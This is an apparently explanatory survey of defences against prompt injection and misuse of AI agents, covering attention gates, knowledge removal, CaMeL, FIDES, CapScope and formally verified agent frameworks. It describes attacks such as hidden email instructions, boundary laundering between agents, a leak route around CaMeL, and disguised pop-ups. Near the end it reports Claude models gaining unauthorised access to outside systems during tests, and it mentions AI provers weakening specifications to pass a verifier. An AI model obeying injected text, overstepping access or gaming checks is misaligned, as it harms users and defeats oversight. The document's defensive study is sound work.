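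ASIDE was not among the 12. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) later added it to GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, in *Heads of Security*. They report that it withstood adaptive attacks less well than their own method and that the model lost its ability to use tools, completing only 10% of AgentDojo tasks. They tried several ways of adapting ASIDE to this model and kept the best, though its inventors had designed it for single questions and answers, not for agents.

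Shilov and colleagues propose a method that changes attention directly. Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, which score tokens separately and tend to do different jobs. The software labels every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat format, and each head learns how much to reduce its attention to each kind.

Suppose a head gives equal weight to the user's request and to an instruction hidden in an email. If the head's gate for untrusted text is 0.1, the weights become 1 and 0.1. After rescaling, the user's request gets about 91% of the attention and the hidden instruction 9%. Other heads can still attend to the email normally, so the model can still summarise it. For Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, the developer trains only 46,080 gate values and leaves everything else unchanged.

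| Model and defence | Fixed attacks that succeed | Success of the strongest adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, no defence | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 0% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with attention gates | 0% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no defence | 16% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign | 5% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with attention gates | 0% | 1% |

*Results from Shilov and colleagues on one benchmark of attacks on agents. The adaptive attackers could query the models but not see their weights.*

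On GPT-OSS-20B, testing with the fixed attacks could not distinguish a good defence from no defence. The gates did much better than SecAlign against adaptive attackers, but an attacker who has the weights can still get through. Such an attacker needed roughly three times as much computing to reach a 50% success rate with the gates as without them. Shilov and colleagues accept that no finite set of tests can establish security.

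A learned gate can approach zero but never reach it, so a little of the hidden instruction always gets through. Setting the gates for untrusted text to exactly zero in every head would block the instruction completely, but it would also prevent the model from reading the email it was supposed to summarise.

The gates also had side effects. Llama-3.3-70B kept most of its ability on three of four agent benchmarks, but on the fourth its success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 34% to 18%. When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails and report any suspicious instructions, the share it reported fell from 11% to 3% after the gates were added. A model that ignores an attack may also fail to mention it, which is a drawback for anyone who uses monitoring as a second line of defence.

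*Semantic Overlays*, by Penman (2026), adds small networks to an unchanged model. These networks edit the model's internal state wherever the software has marked text as untrusted. On a model with 9 billion parameters, they cut the success rate of fixed attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 12.8% to zero. An attacker with access to the model's weights succeeded on 72% of 50 items from another benchmark. Training the added networks against such attacks reduced this to 14%.

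Separate channels make prompt injection harder, sometimes much harder, but nobody has proved an upper limit on how often it succeeds. They also depend on the software labelling every piece of text correctly. If a user pastes a stranger's email into the instruction box, the model will treat it as the user's own words.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Separate channels don't help when the user is the attacker. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it until it stops refusing harmful requests. A model that never learned how to make a biological weapon is safer against this attack, because the attacker has to teach it how first.

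O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They searched the training data for suspicious terms, then used a classifier to decide which of the flagged documents to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

They then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats, as an attacker might. The models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. An attacker could still afford this much training. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments was trained on almost 900 times as many tokens.

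Filtering also fails if the attacker can supply the missing information another way. The filtered models could still use dangerous facts that appeared in their prompt, so giving them a search engine may restore much of what the filter removed. No theorem establishes what a model can work out from the remaining documents, so the evidence that filtering works consists of failed attacks.

A filter also has to find nearly all the dangerous documents, and it removes their content for everyone, including vaccine researchers. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced a method that lets the model learn the material but confines what it learns to parameters the developer can delete. The developer could then keep the full model for approved users and release the version without those parameters.

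In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. With gradient routing, the developer reserves some weights for a topic such as virology. When the model trains on a document labelled as virology, the program zeroes the adjustments to all other weights, so only the reserved ones change. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights.

The method can tolerate some missing labels. Suppose the filter overlooks one virology document in ten. By the time the model trains on one of these, the reserved weights already predict much of its content, so little error is left for the other weights to correct. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Data filtering lacks this protection because the model learns from every document the filter misses.

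*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested an improved version of gradient routing called selective gradient masking, which blocks more of the unwanted adjustments. The researchers trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove knowledge of biology while keeping everything else. When some labels were wrong, the new method removed more biology knowledge for the same loss of general knowledge than either data filtering or the original gradient routing. Fine-tuning could restore the biology knowledge, but it took seven times as many steps as for a model that had unlearned biology after ordinary training.

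The original method also made training inefficient. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, a model trained with it had learned about as much by the end of training as a model with a simple data filter had learned a fifth of the way through. The improved method was more efficient, but it was tested on a model of 254 million parameters, which is hundreds of times smaller than Llama-3.3-70B. In a larger model, knowledge of biology may be harder to separate from chemistry or medicine, and deleting it could do more damage.

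### Capping how fast outputs can change

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of L, moving the input by a distance d can change the output by at most L × d. Unlike deleted knowledge or separate channels, the bound gives a proof that covers every small change to the input, including those no tester has thought of.

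A model gives each option a score called a logit and chooses the option with the highest score. Suppose each logit has Lipschitz constant L, so that moving the input by a distance d changes the logit by at most L × d. If the top two logits differ by g, an attacker who moves the input by d can lower the first and raise the second, shrinking the gap by at most 2 × L × d. The answer therefore cannot change while d is smaller than g/(2L), which is called the certified radius. With a gap of 3 and a constant of 10, the certified radius is 0.15.

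Analysts can calculate such bounds for a finished network, but the results are often too loose to be useful. Enforcing a bound during training keeps it small. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, and it is simple to calculate the most that a table can stretch the distance between two inputs. After each update, the training program scales down any table that stretches distances too much.

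Limiting the total stretch is difficult because stretching multiplies from layer to layer. If each of 12 layers can double a distance, the whole network could stretch it by a factor of 2^12, or 4,096. Keeping the total at 10 would require an average factor of about 1.21 per layer, which leaves each layer much less freedom to separate inputs that look similar but need different answers.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues measured how much accuracy transformers lose under this restriction in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025). A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 2 reached 60% accuracy at predicting Shakespeare's text. On more varied internet text, a transformer with 145 million parameters and a constant of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model.

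To match the ordinary model, the researchers had to let the bound rise to 10^264. With the same gap of 3, the certified radius would be 1.5 × 10^−264, which is useless. The bound assumes that every layer stretches distances as much as it can and that all the worst cases coincide. The network is almost certainly far less sensitive than that, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

Even the smaller bound provides little assurance against attacks that change words. In a language model, distance is measured between embeddings, and replacing a word moves its embedding all the way to that of the new word. If two words were a distance of 1 apart, a radius of 0.15 would not cover swapping them. With a constant of 10, the gap between the top two logits would have to exceed 20 to cover that one swap, and a prompt injection usually adds whole sentences.

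The bound is a better fit for images and sensor readings, where an attacker can make many tiny changes that people would not notice. For these inputs, the proof holds even if the attacker knows all the weights. The user has to trust both the program that measured the stretching and the computer's arithmetic, since rounding errors could push a network slightly over its limit. Like the voting certificates, the proof guarantees that small changes to the input won't change the network's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

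## Keeping untrusted data from steering an agent

Separate channels inside a model make it less likely to obey instructions in a stranger's email, but nobody has proved how much less. Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes obey them and build the surrounding software so that this does little harm. In this setting, the attacker can write text that the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a file, but cannot change the user's request, the model or the software. The model has no harmful aims of its own.

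The designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) follow one principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. Sending a payment or deleting a file would count. Even an answer on the screen can do damage, for instance if it contains a link that sends private data to the attacker's website.

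They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can reliably meet this standard, so they describe six designs that each limit what the agent can do.

### Six restricted designs

The strictest design is the action selector. The model turns the user's request into an action from a fixed list and never receives the result. For example, a shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. Hostile text in the order can't affect the model, because the model never receives it. But the agent can't take actions outside the list or react to what an action returns.

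In plan-then-execute, the model sees the results of its actions but has to choose those actions beforehand. If the user wants today's schedule sent to their boss, the agent commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot add another action or change the recipient, though it can rewrite the message. The agent can't change its plan when it finds something unexpected.

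Map-reduce suits jobs that split into small, independent pieces. For example, an agent can find this month's invoices by having a separate model read each file and answer only yes or no. The agent then emails the matching files to the accounts department. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the agent treats the other files. The design is of little use when the answer depends on reading several files together.

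The dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, is more general. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as $ADDRESS, and the privileged model can request an email to $ADDRESS without seeing the address itself. The privileged model must therefore plan without knowing what the untrusted text says, and an attacker may still corrupt the stored value.

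In code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a complete program, which can include conditions and calls to quarantined models. This is more flexible than a fixed list of actions, but hostile text can still alter the values the program handles.

The sixth design, context minimisation, deals with hostile text in the user's own request. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search, removes the request from its context, and writes its reply from the search results. It may then miss details that an honest customer wanted it to consider.

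### How CaMeL handles a poisoned note

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines code-then-execute with permission checks. Its name is short for "capabilities for machine learning". In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource, such as a file, and gives the holder certain rights to it. CaMeL instead uses the word for tags that its software attaches to data.

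In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the system with an example from DeepMind's paper. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes.

The privileged model sees the request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, along these lines:

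```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. Each `ask_reader` line sends the notes to the quarantined model and stores its answer. The interpreter also tags every value with its origin and the people who may read it. Because `address` comes from the notes, which other people can edit, the interpreter treats it as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy.

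Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes telling the agent to delete every file. The privileged model fixed the plan before any model read the notes, and the program contains no step that deletes anything. The quarantined model might try to follow the attacker's instruction, but it has no tools, so it cannot delete the files itself.

The attacker could instead write a false address for Bob. The quarantined model cannot detect that it is false, so the program tries to send the document to the attacker. The dual-model pattern alone would allow this. CaMeL's policy permits emails only to trusted recipients, so the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user to approve it. If the notes are genuine and Bob is already a trusted contact, the interpreter allows the email without asking the user.

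The attacker might also leave the address alone and replace the document's name with the name of a salary list. The rule about recipients doesn't help, because Bob is a trusted recipient. The record of permitted readers helps if it shows that Bob may not read the salary list. If the attacker picks a document that Bob may read, Bob still receives the wrong document.

CaMeL therefore guarantees that untrusted text cannot add steps to the program and that no tool call breaks the policy. This holds even if neither model recognises an attack, but it depends on a correct interpreter, correct records of where data came from and who may read it, a suitable policy and an honest request from the user.

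Privacy also improves because the company that runs the privileged model never sees the notes. A smaller model on the user's own computer can read them.

### FIDES and the rule for combining labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Information-flow control labels data by origin and secrecy, and blocks any flow the labels forbid. In FIDES, an integrity label marks each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.

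When the agent combines several pieces of data, the result is trusted only if every piece is trusted, and only people who may read every piece may read the result. Suppose Mia, Omar and Lena may read a budget, while Omar, Lena and Tom may read a contract. Only Omar and Lena may read a summary of both. If the contract came from an untrusted source, the summary is untrusted too.

Software checks these labels before every tool call. One policy allows a consequential action only if trusted data alone led to it. Another allows the agent to send information only if every recipient has permission to read it. Developers can relax the first policy for part of a call, for example by allowing an email to contain text from the web as long as the recipient's address comes from a trusted source.

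CaMeL writes its whole program at the start, whereas FIDES chooses one action at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES hides it in a variable, so the planning model can continue without reading it. Sometimes the planning model needs some information from the text. For example, if the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting requested by email, the next action depends on whether an email contains such a request.

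FIDES can restrict a quarantined model to answering that question yes or no. An attacker may be able to force the wrong answer, but cannot fit a new instruction into one bit. A choice among eight options would carry three bits. The answer still comes from untrusted text, so the developer has to write a policy that accepts it.

### The ideal of non-interference

Such systems aim for non-interference. For untrusted data, this means that the agent must take the same protected actions in any two runs that differ only in what the attacker wrote. For secrets, it means that an outsider must see the same behaviour in any two runs that differ only in secret data. Language models generate text partly at random, so for them the definition compares the probability of each outcome. The definition usually leaves out whether a run finishes.

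FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, a weaker property than full non-interference. It prevents the agent from copying a secret into an email, but not from revealing the secret through its choice of actions. If an agent emails a supplier only when a company's bank balance is above $10,000, the supplier learns something about the balance even if the email doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues consider full non-interference too restrictive because it would effectively ban publicly visible actions once the agent has read anything secret.

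CaMeL tracks some of these indirect flows, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies a gap. If a program tests a secret balance and sends an email as a direct result, CaMeL blocks the email. A program can get round this with two variables, `rich` and `tmp`, which both start as true. If the balance is high, the program sets `tmp` to false. Then, if `tmp` is still true, it sets `rich` to false, so `rich` stays true only if the balance is high.

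When the balance is high, the program skips that last step, so `rich` stays true and CaMeL never marks it as secret. The program can send an email whenever `rich` is true, which reveals that the balance is high. An attacker who can only edit data would struggle to make CaMeL's planner write this program, since the planner doesn't read that data. But the policy is supposed to protect secrets whatever program the planner writes.

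Garby and colleagues also point out that CaMeL retries failed programs using software that its tracking doesn't cover. Each failure can leak one bit of a secret, so enough retries could leak all of it. Their own system, LLMbda, has a machine-checked proof of probabilistic non-interference.

### What protection costs

AgentDojo, the benchmark used in most of these tests, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. In the original CaMeL evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% without protection. No attack within the threat model succeeded. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports these results and that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

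FIDES also stopped every attack that its policies covered. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. When its policy checks were turned off, FIDES let 21 through. The checks made ordinary tasks harder to complete, but FIDES usually lost fewer of them than an agent with the same checks but no hidden variables.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
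|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

*Share of tasks completed by GPT-4o when nobody was attacking, from Costa and colleagues.*

The average completion rate across the four environments fell from 84% for the ordinary agent to 50% for FIDES, partly because GPT-4o mishandled the variables. OpenAI's o1 used them better and raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

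CaMeL reduces task completion less with more recent models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) applied CaMeL to teams of agents and tested five models. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

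They also adapted AgentDojo for teams and ran 949 attacks on each model. CaMeL cut the success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, and from 1.5% to 0% for Fable 5. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL.

However, these tests don't show how much policy checks reduce task completion, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies. Without them, CaMeL keeps the plan fixed but would still send Bob's document to the false address. Garby and colleagues found that turning on the policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed. Their own agent, with its checks always on, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without checks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. This suggests that better design can recover much of the lost performance, though they tested their agent in only one of AgentDojo's four environments.

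### Agents that give orders to other agents

The few attacks that got past CaMeL in the team tests all worked the same way. In one demonstration, a user asked a lead agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications. A database agent fetched the applications, which contained a hidden instruction to email them to an outsider. The lead agent summarised them and pasted the summary into its request to a messaging agent.

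Each agent ran CaMeL, so neither the lead agent nor the database agent changed its plan. But the messaging agent treated everything in the lead agent's request as coming from its user, so it followed the hidden instruction and emailed the applications to the outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask for, every hierarchical team with a source of untrusted data has this weakness, even if each agent is secure on its own. To prevent it, they pass data between agents separately from instructions and use an interpreter to block any instruction containing a tool's output. With this defence, no attack in their tests succeeded, and the two strongest models lost less than one further percentage point on the maintenance benchmark.

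Coding agents have a related problem, because different parts of a job need different permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to fix failing tests. A planted test file prints an official-looking request to add a new signing key to the source code. The key belongs to the attacker, who can then forge login credentials. Fixing the tests also requires changes to the source code, so a single policy for the whole job cannot forbid them.

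The CapScope system gives each sub-agent its own permissions. The sub-agent that runs the tests reads the hostile message but cannot edit source code, which another sub-agent is allowed to do. A model proposes the permissions for the whole job from the developer's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary software then fixes those permissions as an upper limit before any agent opens a file.

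Bouras and colleagues ran 75 trials of each setup on five small Python projects, using a single model. The attacker's action took place in 47 of the 75 trials without restrictions and 46 of those with a standard list of forbidden operations. A policy written for the task but shared by all the agents reduced the number to 33, and CapScope reduced it to 3. With CapScope, the agents completed 68 of the 75 repairs, compared with 72 without restrictions, but the average time rose from 145 seconds to 316, partly because agents kept retrying blocked actions.

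In the three successful attacks, the sub-agents had permissions that the repair didn't require. CapScope also cannot control what an allowed command does once it starts. Running the tests means running the project's own code, so the developer still needs a sandbox to contain it.

### When the plan depends on what the agent finds

A fixed plan works badly when the user wants the agent to take directions from the data. In some of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to open a file and follow the instructions inside, which is what FIDES is supposed to prevent. Costa and colleagues found that the right actions depended on the data in about 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks, but only 5% of office tasks.

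Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the CaMeL teams' failures on ordinary tasks to the planner having to commit to a plan before the tools returned any results. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The lead agent's program then continued with the wrong data.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to secure because each click depends on what the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had CaMeL's planner write plans in advance that covered many possible screens, while a separate model identified what was actually on the screen. The plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo.

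An unprotected agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 of the benchmark's automatically checked tasks. The protected version completed 28% of these on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts, but reaching 57% in practice requires a way to pick out the successful attempt. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES added 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planner the full history at every step.

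### Misleading text that breaks no rule

When a plan has several branches, an attacker can trick the agent into following one of them without changing the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Many of the computer-use plans include a step that closes cookie pop-ups. When the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie pop-up, the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site.

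Checking the page's code stopped some versions of the attack, but a check by a second model did not reliably stop the rest. A policy for clicks is difficult to write because the tool call contains only screen coordinates, which don't show what the click will do.

Hostile data doesn't have to contain an instruction. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) lists false financial values and malicious software packages among the things an attacker can plant. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a regular supplier's latest invoice, and an attacker has changed the amount. The recipient is trusted and payment is part of the plan, so a policy that checks only the recipient will allow the payment. A policy that also requires a trusted amount would catch the false invoice, but it would also stop the agent from paying genuine invoices without approval.

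### Policies and tired users

Someone has to write these policies and keep them up to date. Willison is nervous about giving ordinary users this job, and says that after two decades working on application security he still hasn't fully mastered Amazon's cloud permissions system. Someone also has to label the data. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so an oversight can remove the protection without any visible failure.

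CapScope shows that a model can do some of this work but makes mistakes. In two of the 75 trials, it left out a permission that the repair needed. An agent can recover from such an omission by asking the user, as CaMeL does when an email address is unfamiliar. But if the questions come too often, people start approving everything. Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while tired from jet lag.

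The 2026 tests don't show how often users would face these questions, since Bouras and colleagues turned approvals off and Peters-Gill and colleagues had no policies to trigger them. As a rough guide, turning on FIDES's checks lowered task completion by 4.5 to 16.2 percentage points, depending on the environment, and a user could perhaps have let the agent finish many of the lost tasks by approving a blocked action. The same checks lowered the ordinary agent's completion rate by 38 points on office tasks and 73 on Slack tasks. Keeping untrusted text away from the planner therefore probably spares users many interruptions.

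### Whether better models will be enough

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue that training can never replace boundaries of this kind. Like Pant and colleagues, they conclude that training cannot guarantee that a model will keep commands and data apart. Their theorem is only that some attack will succeed with a probability above zero, so a model that failed once in a billion attempts would satisfy it and still be safe enough for most purposes.

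One argument for relying on better models is that they may already be close to resisting attacks on their own. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, while the two strongest models completed 13 fewer maintenance tasks in every 100 with it. A company could reasonably prefer a small risk of a successful attack to a certain loss of useful work.

That argument depends on how hard the attacks were, and they came from a fixed collection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the result as general resistance, and cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model. The tests of attention gates showed that a model can resist every fixed attack and still fail against most adaptive ones.

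Attackers also succeed more often when they can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been about 99%, so the model did withstand some attacks consistently. OpenAI considers it unlikely that anyone will ever completely solve prompt injection.

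Researchers have tested deterministic defences mostly against fixed attacks, so there is less evidence of how well they stop attacks designed to get round them. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one such attack, written by hand, against Progent, a program that checks an agent's tool calls against written rules. On a model with 7 billion parameters, Progent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. A stronger adaptive attack might succeed more often.

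Even so, an attacker can keep trying different wording to find some that gets past a model's training, whereas making an agent break an enforced rule requires a mistake in the software, the labels or the policy, which developers can fix once they find it. That advantage seems worth the tasks the agent can no longer complete if it can move money or read private files. An agent that only drafts text for its user to check may do well enough with a better model alone.

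Better models also reduce the number of tasks that fail because of the boundaries, as stronger planners do under CaMeL. They are needed against the false invoice too, because the boundaries don't stop a harmful action that the user has allowed. Bhattarai and Vu accept this limit, noting that someone with permission to send emails can still send a harmful one.

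## Proving the software around an untrusted model

CaMeL and similar designs assume that the model has no harmful aims and that attackers can only feed it text. But a model might contain a backdoor or have learned harmful aims in training. A stricter threat model treats the model as the adversary and assumes that it will try any action the software offers. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) calls this the strongest threat model a proof can use without relying on the model's inner workings.

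*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) compares its approach to a nuclear reactor whose control rods drop under gravity when active control fails. In an AI agent, the equivalent of the rods is the agent framework, the software that receives the model's output and carries out its actions. Like the guard program on the email assistant, a framework is ordinary code that engineers can prove things about.

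### A model that may return anything

The developer first declares a type, a fixed list of the kinds of action the agent can request and the details each contains. For example, "read a file" includes a path and "call a tool" includes the tool's name. The developer then represents the model as a procedure that returns some action of this type but contains no code.

Because the procedure is empty, the verifier (a program that checks proofs about code) cannot assume anything about which action the procedure will return. It accepts the framework only if the safety policy holds for every action the type allows. The proof therefore covers all sequences of actions, including any that a much more capable model might choose in future, whereas a test with 1,000 attacks covers only 1,000 sequences.

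### The soundness theorem

The theorem compares two descriptions of the framework. The abstract design, M, is a simple account of how the framework should behave, and the implementation, I, follows the real code. At each step, the framework starts in a state s, receives an action a from the model, produces an event e (its effect on the outside world), and ends in a state s′. The policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true if that step is allowed. When the framework refuses an action, the event is "no effect", so the policy limits what happens without limiting what the model can ask for.

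The proof needs a safe design. Whatever actions the model chooses, every step of M must satisfy its policy, Π_M.

It also needs refinement, which means that the implementation never does anything the design could not do. The two must start in matching states. From any pair of matching states, whenever I takes a step, M must be able to take a step with the same action and a matching event, and the new states must match as well. If M's step satisfies Π_M, then I's step must satisfy the implementation's policy, Π_I. The theorem is then:

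```
every step of every run of M satisfies Π_M,  and  I refines M
⇒  every step of every run of I satisfies Π_I
```

Suppose an agent may take at most three actions. The design keeps a counter and rejects further actions once the counter reaches 3. The implementation keeps a list of past actions and checks its length. Their states match when the counter equals the length of the list. If the model requests a fourth action, both reject it and the states still match.

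Suppose the programmer made a mistake, and the code refuses an action only when the list has more than three entries. The implementation would carry out the fourth action, but the design has no matching step, so the proof fails and exposes the mistake. Without such a mistake, the starting states match, so the first step is safe and leads to matching states, which makes the second step safe, and so on for a run of any length.

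### How AI wrote the proof for PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines whose interface has four kinds of action. Their policy lets an agent read files only in its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. They believe this is the first such proof for an agent framework.

The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny translates the verified code into Python to run it. When the researchers gave the Python version a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only the permitted ones.

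Writing such proofs by hand takes a lot of expert work, so the researchers had AI do it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored PocketFlow's code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specification and the proof. A mistake in the proof does little harm, because Dafny rejects it and the AI tries again. A mistake in the specification is riskier, because Dafny will accept a correct proof of a useless property. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) warns that an agent rewarded for passing the verifier can weaken a specification until it is trivial.

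To prevent this, the AI had to write the safety property without seeing PocketFlow's code. It saw only the interface and a template, so it couldn't simply describe what the code already did. The specification then had to pass three tests:

- Dafny could read it and found no type errors within 30 seconds.
- Dafny rejected a version of the proof with its contents removed. If an empty proof is enough, the specification demands nothing.
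- Dafny rejected a version in which an AI had planted a plausible error.

The researchers ran this process on two PocketFlow workflows, with and without hiding the code. Dafny accepted all the final proofs, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

However, one nearly empty specification passed all three tests. The second workflow was supposed to read only approved documents, but the template could record only files and tool calls. When the AI could see the code, it left the list of tool calls empty. The rule that every tool call must be on the approved list was then true because there were no tool calls, and nothing restricted which documents the agent read. When the AI could not see the code, it recorded the documents as tool calls, so the rule applied to them.

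Moon and Varshney suggest also testing that each rule applies to something. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* goes further and requires a person to review a specification before it is trusted. Human review seems necessary, because a rule can apply to every action and still be wrong.

### What the proof still relies on

The model, its training and its prompts are all outside the trusted computing base. The parts that remain are:

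- the policy and the definitions of which states and events match;
- Dafny's verifier and compiler;
- the small program that turns the model's text into actions;
- whatever ensures that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world.

A policy can be wrong in small ways. For example, the PocketFlow theorem requires the path of every file the agent reads to start with the workspace folder. If this rule only compares text, it would accept `/project/../home/taxes.pdf`, which starts with `/project` but leads outside it because the two dots mean "go up one folder". Other code would have to resolve such paths before the check.

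The last item on the list is effect exclusivity, the assumption that every external effect passes through the verified interface. If the agent can also run its own Python code, or if its computer has another network connection, the theorem is still true but doesn't cover effects produced in those ways. Other proofs make similar assumptions. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) assumes that actions have no side effects beyond those in its model, and *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) assumes that everything an agent sends goes through a known exit.

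Passwords and other credentials can help enforce this. *Proof of Execution* (2026) shows that a record of an agent's effects is complete if only the enforcing component holds the credentials needed to cause them. If the mail server accepts only the guard program's password, an agent that bypasses the guard cannot send email through that server. Credentials don't stop an agent from reaching public websites, which accept requests from anyone, so the developer also has to block the agent's direct access to the network.

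*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon framework that builds the restriction into its programming language. Code that reads a file or contacts a website must supply a token for that operation, and only one part of the program can create each type of token. Code that would forge a token or bypass the system won't compile. The framework has machine-checked proofs of several properties, including that an agent cannot give a new sub-agent more authority than it has.

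But these proofs cover only individual checks, and Eisenach and colleagues say they have no safety theorem for a whole session. The proofs also depend on the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), six small C files and several standard programs working correctly.

Effect exclusivity also guarantees little if the interface is too broad. An action such as "run this command" can do almost anything, so a proof that the agent used only permitted actions would reveal very little about what it did. Moon and Varshney accept that the strength of their guarantee depends on how narrow an interface the developer chooses. PocketFlow is a small test because it has only four kinds of action, and it is not yet clear how well the method works for frameworks with dozens.

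### When test environments had an open connection

Several incidents in 2026 showed how easily effect exclusivity can fail. Anthropic's September report described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had instructions to attack a fictional target. Their prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

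According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor the partner that built the tests knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs in July. That review missed one of the four incidents. A later search of 481 million records found no other cases as severe.

The connection was already open, so the models did not have to break out of anything. A proof about the agent framework would not have helped if it had assumed, as everyone involved did, that the test machines were isolated. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

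The company at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the configuration was only partly to blame, because the models had also disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

Telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't restrict it, and may have made matters worse by leading it to doubt that real systems were real. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation, allow no connection except to the model, and keep access keys outside the environment.

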